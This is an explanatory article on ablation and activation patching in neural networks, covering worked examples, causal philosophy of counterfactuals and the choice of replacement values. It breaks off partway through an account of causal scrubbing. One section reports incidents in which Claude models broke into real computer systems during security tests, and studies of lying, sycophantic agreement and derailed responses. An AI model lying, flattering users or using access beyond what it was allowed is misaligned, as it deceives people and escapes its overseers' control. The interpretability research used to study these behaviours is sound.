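# Ablation and activation patching: do altered network states show what would have happened otherwise?

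## Background: how values inside a network are read and replaced

Ablation and activation patching are methods for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given output. A researcher runs the network on an input, overwrites one of the values it computes along the way, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how the output changes. In ablation, the new value is meant to remove the part's contribution. In activation patching, the new value is the one the same part had on a different input. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that trained networks carry out.

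In *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace the current wave of such experiments to 2017 and 2018, when researchers forced individual neurons on or off. They credit a 2020 paper by Vig and colleagues with making the approach popular. Activation patching has several other names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

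The measurements are exact, but researchers disagree about what they mean because the new value often puts the network into a state that no input would produce. The network's behavior in that state may not show what would have happened if the part had worked differently on a real input.

### What a transformer computes

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It returns a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, so that a token whose logit is d higher than another's is e^d times as likely.

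Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes the token and its position in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at each position. This running sum is the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update at token position i and layer l as

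h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a is the contribution of the attention heads and m is the contribution of the MLP.

Attention heads carry information from one position to another. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading the residual streams at the current and earlier positions, giving each position a weight, gathering information according to those weights and writing the result into the current stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network inside the layer that works on the current position alone. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits.

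Components in different layers interact through the residual stream. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) gives the simplest example, in which a head in the first layer adds a vector to the stream and a head in the second layer reads it. Overwriting the first head's output therefore changes the input of every later component that reads it.

An activation is a number or vector that a part of the network computes while processing an input. A component is a part whose output a researcher can replace. It may be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons.

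### Overwriting one equation

A trained network is a set of equations, one for each activation, with no randomness. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a deterministic causal model, in which each variable has a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. When the mechanisms form no loops, as in a transformer's pass over a text, the equations have exactly one solution for each input. An intervention, written do(a = ã), replaces the mechanism for activation a with the constant ã. Everything upstream of a stays the same, and the network recomputes everything downstream.

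The effect of the intervention is the difference in some measure m of the output between two runs on the same input x. Mueller and colleagues write this difference, called the indirect effect, as m(x | a = a₁) − m(x | do(a = a₂)), where a₁ is the value that the input produces by itself and a₂ is the value that the researcher imposes. Researchers who study weather, brains or economies can only estimate such differences, but Geiger and colleagues point out that in a network a researcher can measure and set every variable with perfect precision. Whether the second term describes "what would have happened" depends on which counterfactual is meant.

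Interventions can mislead because the input fixes all the activations together. A natural state is a set of activations that some input produces without interference, and an altered state is the set that results from an intervention. Suppose a toy network has an input x that is either 1 or −1. Two components copy the input, so a = x and b = x, and the output is y = a + b + 10(a − b)². On both inputs a equals b, so the squared term is zero and y is 2 or −2. If we run the network on x = 1 with do(a = −1), b still equals 1 and y is 40. Setting a to zero, its average over the two inputs, gives 11. Both results follow correctly from the equations, but neither resembles anything the network does on a real input, and 40 would be a badly misleading measure of how much a normally matters.

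In this example, a takes the imposed value of −1 on half of all inputs, so only the combination with b = 1 is new. The same can happen inside a single vector. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, using a disc of radius r to represent the natural values of a two-number activation. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the center and so outside the disc. Their proof extends to most other shapes, but not to boxes whose sides line up with the axes.

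*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reports that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states in a transformer, so each natural state comes from only one prompt. Prompts form a countable set, and the states they produce are isolated points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change a model's behavior, almost surely produces a state that no prompt yields. Even if the vector is chosen to match another prompt's state exactly at one position, the steered state almost surely fails to match at the next. The theorem concerns only exact equality, however, and does not give the distance between steered and natural states. Even a change too small to affect any output would produce a state that no prompt yields, so the lack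 of a matching prompt does not by itself discredit an experiment.

A researcher can avoid the problem by replacing the residual stream after a given layer, at every position, with its values from another input. The later layers then compute exactly what they compute on that input, but this only reproduces the other run. To single out one component, the researcher has to replace only some of the values, and the later layers then receive a mixture of values from the two runs.

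### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

The standard procedure uses two prompts that differ in one respect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with "The Eiffel Tower is in", completed by "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", completed by "Rome".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
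2. In the corrupted run, it processes the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but one component's activation comes from the clean run.

If "Paris" returns in the third run, the component apparently carried information about which landmark the prompt named. The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest and compares the effects.

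A common measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong answer. To put different prompts on one scale, Zhang and Nanda normalize it:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Suppose the clean logit difference is 3 and the corrupted one is −3, because the corrupted prompt favors the other answer equally strongly. A patch that only removes the preference between the two answers brings the difference to 0 and scores 0.5.

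Meng and colleagues used an early version of the procedure to try to find where a model retrieves facts. They corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle", for example), instead of writing a second prompt. Across 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single clean vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

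Patching also works in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. This tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behavior, while patching a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the neuron in the clean run breaks the completion. In a corrupted run made of random words, restoring the neuron brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. When two components can each produce the behavior alone, restoring either one brings it back, but corrupting only one has no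 effect.

Patching in either direction reveals only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, a component that detects that a place name should come next behaves the same way for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, so patching between those prompts does not reveal it, no matter how much the answer depends on it.

An ablation needs no matched second prompt. The main types differ in the replacement value:

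- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference distribution, a chosen set of inputs with their frequencies.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it had on another input, drawn at random from the reference distribution.
- Noise ablation adds random noise to it.
- Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced, sets it to the constant that harms the model's performance least on average.

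Adding noise leaves some information about the current input in the component, while the other four methods remove all of it. The choice of method can change a component's measured importance several times over.

### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence about these methods comes from one small task in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called the task indirect object identification and generated sentences for it from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference is the logit of the right name (here "Mary") minus that of the wrong one ("John"), and it averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as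 likely as the wrong one. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind this behavior, meaning the subset of components and connections that carries it out. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads, which they describe as working in three steps. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this signal to steer attention away from the repeated name. A last group, the name mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output.

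Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Wang and colleagues first replaced activations with zeros and got noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant background. They switched to mean ablation, which requires a reference distribution to average over. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. They therefore took the averages from control prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". These prompts keep the grammar but have no repeated name and no single plausible answer. The team averaged within each template so that the words at a given position always had the same grammatical role.

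Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's behavior when the rest is ablated. To test the 26-head circuit, averages replaced the attention outputs outside it, while the MLPs ran as usual. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, or 87% of the full performance. Because the circuit makes up only 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position, this result comes from a network with almost 99% of its attention outputs replaced, a state very unlike any that a sentence produces.

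### When a model has misbehaved

Researchers now use the same experiments to explain harmful conduct as well as how models complete sentences about drinks. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The investigators read the models' written reasoning, analyzed activations, and re-ran the models from chosen points with edited evidence. Editing the text changes the input, so the network stays in natural states. This can show which evidence would have stopped the model, but identifying a component as the cause requires overwriting that component's values.

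Claims that a component caused some misbehavior usually rest on removing or replacing values inside the network. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed one direction from the residual stream at all 80 layers of a model. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23. This control is weaker than it looks, because a random direction in a large space usually carries very little of the activation, so removing it hardly disturbs the network. *Representations in Motion* (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for lying. It replaced activations in honest runs with averages from lying runs and measured how far the model's preference between "True" and "False" moved.

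Which heads appear responsible for a behavior can also depend on the type of experiment. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies models that adopt a user's wrong answer. Patching between a prompt that states an opinion and one that does not isolates the part of a head's output that varies with the opinion. Zero ablation removes the head's whole contribution, including anything useful it does, so a head that carries the opinion strongly can still be a poor one to remove.

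In each of these studies, researchers changed an internal value, saw the behavior change, and drew a conclusion about how the model works when nobody interferes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) observes that this conclusion assumes the model could plausibly be in the altered state.

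## Decide which counterfactual question is being asked

Whether the altered state has to be plausible depends on what the researcher wants to learn from it. Researchers use the same ablation to answer at least three questions:

- What does the component do? In other words, which later values depend on its activation, and how?
- Could the model manage without it?
- What would have happened on this occasion if things had been otherwise?

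Different counterfactual questions can have different answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a gene complex that produces a trait, and a backup complex that stays inactive unless the main one fails, in which case it produces the same trait. A geneticist who only switches off the main complex sees no change and may conclude that it does nothing. To see its effect, the geneticist has to keep the backup inactive while varying the main complex. Neither experiment shows what this organism would have been like if it had inherited a different gene in the ordinary way, because a different parent would have changed much else.

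A network with two components is enough to show how the questions differ. Its input x is 0 or 1. The components h1 and h2 each copy x, and the output is y = |h1 − h2|. The copies agree on either input, so the unmodified network always outputs 0. If a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and overwrites h1 with 0, h2 is still 1 and the output is 1, which no input produces. Would the output have been 1 if h1 had been 0?

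### Lewis's small miracle

Many philosophers would say yes, following Lewis's account of counterfactuals in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some possible world with both A and C is more similar to ours than any world with A but without C. Whether a counterfactual is true therefore depends on which similarities count.

Lewis's main example is the claim that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. If the laws of nature are deterministic, Nixon could have pressed it only if the whole past had been different or if something had broken the laws. Lewis chose the broken law. The past stays exactly as it was until shortly before the moment, a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain (a "tiny miracle"), and events then take their lawful course. To make this world the closest one,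 Lewis ranked the considerations:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of law.
2. Keep the region in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity, even in matters as grave as whether there is a holocaust.

In the two-component network, overwriting h1 breaks one equation and leaves x and h2 as they were. Changing x breaks no equation, but the altered run then differs from the actual one from the start. Lewis ranks a larger perfect match above avoiding a small violation, so by his ranking the output would have been 1. His ranking gives less support to large ablations. Replacing nearly all the attention outputs at once, as Wang and colleagues did to test their circuit, is closer to a widespread violation than to a tiny one. A world with that violation could be the closest only if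 no smaller violation made the supposition true.

Lewis knew that people sometimes reason the other way. Suppose Jim and Jack quarreled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask after a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis called this a back-tracking argument and accepted that it can be correct in special contexts, but he treated the first way of reasoning as standard. One reason, which he took from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, was that we know far too little to work out what else would change if the past were different. That reason carries less weight for a neural network, because its whole past is its input and a researcher can run the network on a different input.

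Lewis also allowed the miracle world a short transition period. A match lying a foot from the striking surface has to cross that gap before it can be struck, so the immediate past must differ slightly too. Overwriting an activation has no such transition. In the example, nothing between x and h1 could change gradually, so any transition would have to alter the input itself.

### Clean interventions

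The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced Lewis's miracle with an operation on equations, written do(a = ã). An ablation performs the same operation when it overwrites an activation.

Setting a value differs from observing it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's barometer example, air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, so a low reading signals a storm, but moving the needle by hand does not cause one. In the two-component network, x corresponds to the air pressure. Observing that h1 is 0 lets us infer that h2 is also 0, but setting h1 to 0 does not.

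James Woodward, a philosopher of science, spelled out what a process must be like to count as an intervention on X for the purpose of learning whether X causes Y:

- It alone fixes the value of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A drug trial breaks this condition when patients recover because they were given a pill, whatever was in it.
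- Nothing that causes the intervention affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Every other cause of Y keeps its value, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

Overwriting h1 with a fixed constant meets all four conditions, including the last, which requires h2 to stay at 1. A clean intervention on one of two components with a shared cause has to leave the other unchanged, so the combination that no input produces is not a sign of a careless experiment. Adding noise to the input token vectors is not a clean intervention on any single attention head, because the noise also reaches the output through all the other heads.

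Woodward's account also explains why an effect must be stated relative to background circumstances. Suppose the two inputs are equally common. Setting h1 to 0 gives an output of 0 on one input and 1 on the other, and setting h1 to 1 reverses these outputs. The average output is 0.5 either way, even though changing h1 changes the output on both inputs. Woodward therefore defines an effect as the difference between two interventions in the same circumstances. In a network, that means comparing the interventions on the same input and looking at the individual differences before averaging.

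Pearl's definition of an intervention, by itself, lets a researcher set any variable to any value. Others accept a causal claim only if the intervention is possible in some further sense, though they disagree about which. Woodward considers the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. There may be no physical process that would move the moon without also affecting the tides in another way, such as through the gravity of whatever massive object moved it. He argues that the claim still holds because Newtonian theory determines what would happen if only the moon's pull were different. On this view, the only interventions ruled out are changes that nobody can coherently describe, such as turning a raven into a kitten.

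Overwriting an activation passes this test easily, since researchers do it and the network's equations determine the result. The objection that the model could never have reached that state by itself therefore does not refute the claim that y depends on h1. But this defense applies only to the equations. A description such as "this head carries the name" summarizes how a component behaves on ordinary inputs, and it may be wrong about other states where the equations still hold.

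### Changing the input instead

An interventional counterfactual keeps the background conditions fixed and breaks a mechanism. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) develops the opposite case, in which every mechanism stays intact and the background conditions change just enough to produce the counterfactual value.

In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) give an example with the same structure as h1 and h2. One stop signal controls two production lines, and both have stopped. Would line B have kept running if line A had? If someone had interfered only to keep line A running, the signal would still have stopped line B. If line A had kept running because there was no stop signal, line B would have kept running too. Liu and colleagues accept both answers and say the choice depends on whether the question is about outside interference or a different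 history under the same mechanisms.

In the network, backtracking from h1 = 0 leads to x = 0, the only input that produces it. On that input, h2 and the output are also 0. Here the intervention changes the output and backtracking does not, but the reverse can also happen. In an example that von Kügelgen and colleagues take from Pearl, a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. If an intervention stops one rifleman from firing, the other still kills the prisoner. Under backtracking, that rifleman did not fire because the court gave no order, so nobody fires and the prisoner lives.

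Backtracking often gives more than one answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a model with X = U₁, Y = X + U₂ and Z = X + Y + U₃, where the U's are background conditions. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so U₁ = 1, U₂ = 1 and U₃ = −1. If an intervention had set Y to 3, Z would have been 3. Under backtracking, Z would also have been 3 if the change in Y came from U₂, but 4 if it came from U₁ and 3.5 if it came equally from both. Choosing among these answers requires a measure of how similar two sets of background conditions are.

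With a language model, the corresponding choice is which other prompt to run. In standard patching, the researcher already makes this choice by hand. Running the Colosseum prompt in place of the Eiffel Tower prompt is a backtracking counterfactual, and the patched run then adds an intervention. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that backtracking has no solution when the supposition contradicts the mechanisms, as "h1 is 0 and h2 is 1" does. The same can happen when the supposed value is a mean or a vector of zeros that no prompt produces. Intermediate methods backtrack only as far as needed to reach a natural state.

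Backtracking counterfactuals keep together the features that normally occur together. Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) computed them in *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* for images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be more intense. When they asked what an image would have looked like with higher intensity, the digit also came out thicker.

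But backtracking cannot show how a system is wired. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models which produce the same values under all background conditions also have the same backtracking counterfactuals. For example, the network |h1 − h2| gives the same output for every input as a network that has the same two components but ignores them and always outputs 0. Setting h1 to 0 while x is 1 distinguishes them, because the first network then outputs 1 and the second still outputs 0. Learning what h1 does therefore requires an intervention, and in the first network every informative intervention creates an unnatural state.

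### Settings that cannot be combined

Some combinations of values are impossible in a stronger sense. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) give the example of a simplified model in which a patient's total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL cholesterol. Nobody can set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 and 70 make 190. A standard causal model still allows all three interventions at once, because each one replaces the equation for one variable.

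Beckers and colleagues add a list of permitted states to the model and consider only solutions on that list. If an intervention leaves no permitted solution, every statement about its result is vacuously true, including statements that contradict each other. If an intervention specifies only a higher total cholesterol, it is ambiguous, because the increase could come from LDL, which harms the arteries, or from HDL, which protects them. The researcher removes the ambiguity by stating which variable to disconnect from its usual equation so that it can adjust.

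Directions in activation space have the same ambiguity. Suppose two neurons have the values 2 and 1, and a researcher studying the direction given by their sum wants to set that sum to 0. The researcher could change the values to −1 and 1, to 2 and −2, or to 0.5 and −0.5. The usual method, subtracting the activation's component along the direction, gives the last pair. Later components that read the neurons separately will respond differently to each pair.

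h1 and h2 are equal because they have the same cause. A computer can hold a 0 in one and a 1 in the other, so their equality is not a constraint of this kind. A researcher could still stipulate that only states with h1 = h2 are permitted. Then setting h1 to 0 while x is 1 has no solution, and "the output would be 0" and "the output would be 1" are both vacuously true. If h2 is also disconnected from x, the stipulation forces h2 to 0 and the output is 0. This amounts to patching both components from the run on x = 0.

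| What the researcher does | x | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sets h1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changes the input so that h1 becomes 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets h1 to 0 and makes h2 match it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output of 1 is the right evidence about what h1 does, because it shows that the output depends on h1. Together with the outputs at the other settings, it also shows that the network compares the two copies.

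The same intervention also tests whether the network can work without h1, but only for a stated replacement and with everything else unchanged. With 0 in place of h1, the network still gives its usual output on x = 0 but not on x = 1. If the researcher replaces both h1 and h2 with 0, however, the output is correct on every input. The network needs h1 only because h2 is present, so it would be misleading to say that h1 is necessary for the task.

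What would have happened on this occasion depends on what we suppose. The answer is 1 if we suppose that something had interfered with h1, and 0 if we suppose that h1 had been 0 in the ordinary course of events. People who ask why a deployed model acted as it did usually mean the ordinary course of events, since nobody was overwriting its activations. Everyday speech does not settle which kind of counterfactual is meant. Psychologists cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues found that people backtrack more often when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and mostly do not when asked about its effects. Woodward, whom they also quote, regards the two kinds of counterfactual as "just different, with different truth conditions". Anyone reporting an ablation should therefore say which kind they mean.

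### When a value is the cause of an output

Researchers often want to say that a component's activation caused a particular output. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this actual causality and distinguishes it from general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer".

The simplest test is whether the outcome would have failed to occur but for the supposed cause. It goes wrong when there is a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered it, yet Suzy's throw was clearly the cause. Halpern's definition handles such cases with three conditions. The value X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

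1. X had the value x and the outcome occurred.
2. There is another value for X, and a set of other variables (possibly empty), such that the outcome does not occur when X takes the other value and those variables stay at their actual values.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing does not also count as a cause.

In the story, Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw was a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks, whichever actual facts we hold fixed. The changed value together with the facts held fixed is called a witness. Two earlier versions of the definition, from 2001 and 2005, also allowed the other variables to take values they did not actually have, and needed an extra condition to keep Billy's throw from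 counting as a cause.

In the run on x = 1, h1 was 1 and the output was 0. Setting h1 to 0 makes the output 1, without holding anything else fixed. Halpern proves that a value that passes this test is a cause under all three versions, so h1 = 1 was an actual cause of the output. The same is true of h2.

The definition has an odder consequence when the model treats the input as a variable too. Changing x to 0 leaves the output at 0. But if h1 stays at its actual value of 1 while x changes to 0, h2 becomes 0 and the output is 1. Under the definition, x = 1 is therefore a cause of the output being 0, even though both inputs give 0. Holding variables at their actual values mixes old values with new ones, just as a patched run does, so it does not keep the network in a natural state. Halpern admits he has no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is right, and aims only to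 show that this one is useful.

### Can "normal" mean "on distribution"?

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, added a way to exclude far-fetched witnesses. They begin with a homeowner whose flowers die in hot, dry weather while she is on vacation. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been milder or if the neighbor had watered them. Many people call the weather a cause but not the neighbor, even though the flowers' death depends on both in the same way.

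Halpern and Hitchcock capture the difference by ranking possible worlds by how normal they are. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) summarizes their rule that a witness does not count if its world is less normal than the actual one. If neighbors do not usually water each other's flowers, a world in which the neighbor waters them is less normal, so the neighbor is not a cause. Someone who thinks the neighbor had a duty to help may rank that world higher and conclude that the neighbor is a cause. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) accepts that this makes actual causation partly subjective, though the equations remain its objective core.

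If "normal" is read as "on distribution" when the rule is applied to neural networks, a witness counts only if its state is common enough among natural states. The two-component network then has no permitted witness, because its output differs from 0 only when h1 and h2 differ, and they never differ on any input. Under this reading, nothing caused the output to be 0. That is a defensible answer to someone who asks what made this run differ from other ordinary runs, since nothing did. As an answer about how the network arrives at 0, it leaves out that the output is 0 because h1 and h2 are equal.

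The two ideas also differ in practice, because normality in Halpern and Hitchcock's sense covers what ought to happen as well as what usually happens. Suppose a model lies in response to most prompts of a certain type, and replacing one activation makes it answer honestly. Because lying is common here, ranking states by frequency makes the honest state less normal than the lying one, so the activation would not count as a cause of the lie. It can count as a cause if states are ranked by what the model ought to do, since the honest state is then more normal.

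The rule also compares the witness with the actual run, whereas "on distribution" normally refers to a fixed standard. If the actual prompt is very strange, its own state is rare, so a fairly unusual altered state may be no less normal than the actual one, even though a fixed standard could reject it. Exact frequencies can't rank a transformer's altered states, because almost all of them have a frequency of zero. A workable ranking has to measure how close a state is to natural ones, or how probable states of that general kind are.

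With these changes, "on distribution" can serve as the statistical part of normality. To call an activation the cause of an output in this sense, a researcher would need:

- the original run, with the activation and the output in question
- the replacement value, a list of anything held fixed, and the changed output that results
- a reference distribution and a ranking of whole states, since h1 = 0 is perfectly common by itself and only its combination with h2 = 1 is new
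- evidence that the altered state ranks at least as high as the original one
- a reason for ranking by frequency alone, or a statement of the norms that also enter the ranking

Causal judgments can be a matter of degree. When there are several witnesses, *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* grades the cause by the most normal one. A researcher who has tried several replacement values can likewise report the most natural altered state in which the output still changed.

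## Choose the value that replaces an activation

The result of an ablation depends on which value the researcher substitutes for the original. The researcher has to choose one because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output. The paper reports that the same circuit preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases when zeros replaced everything outside the circuit, but in only 3% when values from other inputs did. Even so, researchers often leave the choice implicit, according to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026).

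### How to compute each value

| Method | Replacement value | What it deletes | What it keeps | How it can leave the natural states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | The component's whole contribution, including its average | Nothing | The component may never output anything close to zero |
| Mean | The component's average over a reference distribution | Whatever sets the current input apart from the average | The average | The average of natural values may not be a natural value |
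| Resample | The component's value on a randomly drawn input | All information about the current input | The usual range and frequency of values | The value fits the drawn input, while other components still carry the current one |
| Noise | The original value plus random noise | Some information, more as the noise grows | The rest of the information | Noise moves the value in directions in which it does not normally vary |
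| Counterfactual input | The component's value on a matched input | What the two inputs do not share | What they share | The network receives a mixture of two similar runs |
| Optimal | The constant that harms performance least on average | All information about the current input | Nothing about the input | The constant can be any value at all |

In a language model, researchers often compute these values separately for each token position, which can leak information. Li and Janson noticed this when using mean ablation on the indirect object task, whose sentences differ in length. If only the longest sentence reaches the last position, the mean there is that sentence's own activation. They pooled the late positions to prevent this. They also left the first position alone, because it holds the same padding token on every input and attention heads may attend to it when nothing in the sentence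 gives a strong signal.

Researchers who add noise to an activation must choose how large to make it. Meng and colleagues corrupted the vectors of a subject's tokens with noise that had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a proposal from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, warns that noise may have no effect if the activation is much larger than the noise, so a null result may reflect only the scale. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead replaces each number in the vector with a draw from a normal distribution that has that number's usual mean and standard deviation. This removes all information about the current input, but it also removes the correlations between the numbers.

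Counterfactual-input ablation uses activation patching to remove information. For the indirect object task, the matched sentence has the same words but different random names. In another common task, GPT-2 small completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year, and the matched sentence has a first year ending in 01, so every completion is equally valid. The two inputs share nearly all their tokens, so most of their activations are similar. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) stress in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the matched sentence largely defines the task. If it swaps one name for a random one, the experiment studies how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it produces the right name.

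Some questions have no matched input. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" shifts every later word by one position, so patching by position from the second sentence into the first would give "city" the activation for "a", and "in" the activation for "city".

### A component whose variation does not matter

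Suppose a component outputs a = 1 on half of all inputs and a = 3 on the other half, and the next unit computes |a − 2|. The unit always outputs 1, so it makes no difference which of the two values the component outputs.

- Zero ablation gives |0 − 2| = 2.
- Mean ablation sets a to 2 and gives 0.
- Resampling sets a to 1 or 3 and gives 1 every time.

A constant of 1 or 3 also gives 1. Noise can also mislead when outputs are averaged. If the researcher adds 1 or −1 at random, the output is 0 half the time and 2 half the time. The average output is 1, which matches the intact network even though every output is wrong.

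The results for zero and the mean correctly show that the unit depends on a, because its output would change if a were 0 or 2. But they aren't evidence that the unit uses the information in a. Only resampling, or a well-chosen constant, shows that the variation in a is irrelevant.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put replacement values on a scale that helps to explain why zero does so badly here. They take two matched inputs and give the component's value on the current input a dose of +1 and its value on the other input a dose of −1. Any other replacement value v then has the dose

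λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the two natural values and Δ is the value on the other input minus the value on the current one. In the example m is 2. When a is 3, zero has a dose of −2, which overshoots the other input's value. When a is 1, zero has a dose of +2, so the supposed removal doubles the component's signal. Zero is neutral only if the midpoint happens to be zero.

In this example, the mean has a dose of 0, so it favors neither input. Ahmad and colleagues treat all doses between −1 and +1 as within the natural range. But no input sets a to its mean of 2, and using that value gives an output of 0, which is as far from the correct output as the output under zero ablation.

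### The case for resampling

Redwood Research argues that the replacement value should depend on the exact claim under test. People who say that a component doesn't matter usually mean that the behavior doesn't depend on which of the component's values goes with which input, though the values may need their normal range and frequencies. Resampling tests this claim because it keeps the range and frequencies but breaks the link to the input. Inserting enormous numbers would test the stronger claim that the network ignores the component's output altogether, but people rarely mean that, and such numbers would wreck almost any model.

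The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* raises three objections to zero and mean ablation:

1. They take the model off distribution in an unprincipled way. If a component's activations are points scattered in a plane, both the origin and the average may lie where there are no points.
2. They can change measured performance unpredictably. Suppose a model that predicts a number gives larger answers when an irrelevant component is at its mean, a state that training never shaped. On data where the model usually guesses too high, mean ablation hurts performance and the component looks useful. On data where it guesses too low, the same ablation improves performance.
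3. They remove variation that the model may rely on. Suppose a model normally uses modules M1 and M2 but has learned to fall back on M3 when M2 outputs zero. If M2's mean is also zero, both ablations bring in M3 and make M2 look idle. Resampling M2 lowers performance and so reveals that the model uses it.

The first objection also applies to resampling, though less strongly. Li and Janson note that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the values of other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values that has almost no chance of occurring. A resampled value occurs naturally, but it may not occur together with the layer's other values, as when h1 and h2 disagree in the previous section's example.

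### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing extends resampling from single components to whole explanations. A researcher states which parts of a network compute which features, and an algorithm then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right. In Redwood's example, the input contains three numbers. According to the explanation, part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B checks the same for the second, part D checks whether either condition holds, and part C is irrelevant.

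1. The algorithm picks a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7), and starts from the output.
2. For each part that the explanation includes, it randomly draws another input that agrees with the reference on the relevant feature. For A it could draw (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. For parts that the explanation leaves out, it draws any input, and all such parts feeding the same unit share one draw.
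4. It repeats these steps upstream until it reaches the input, and computes the output from the substituted values.
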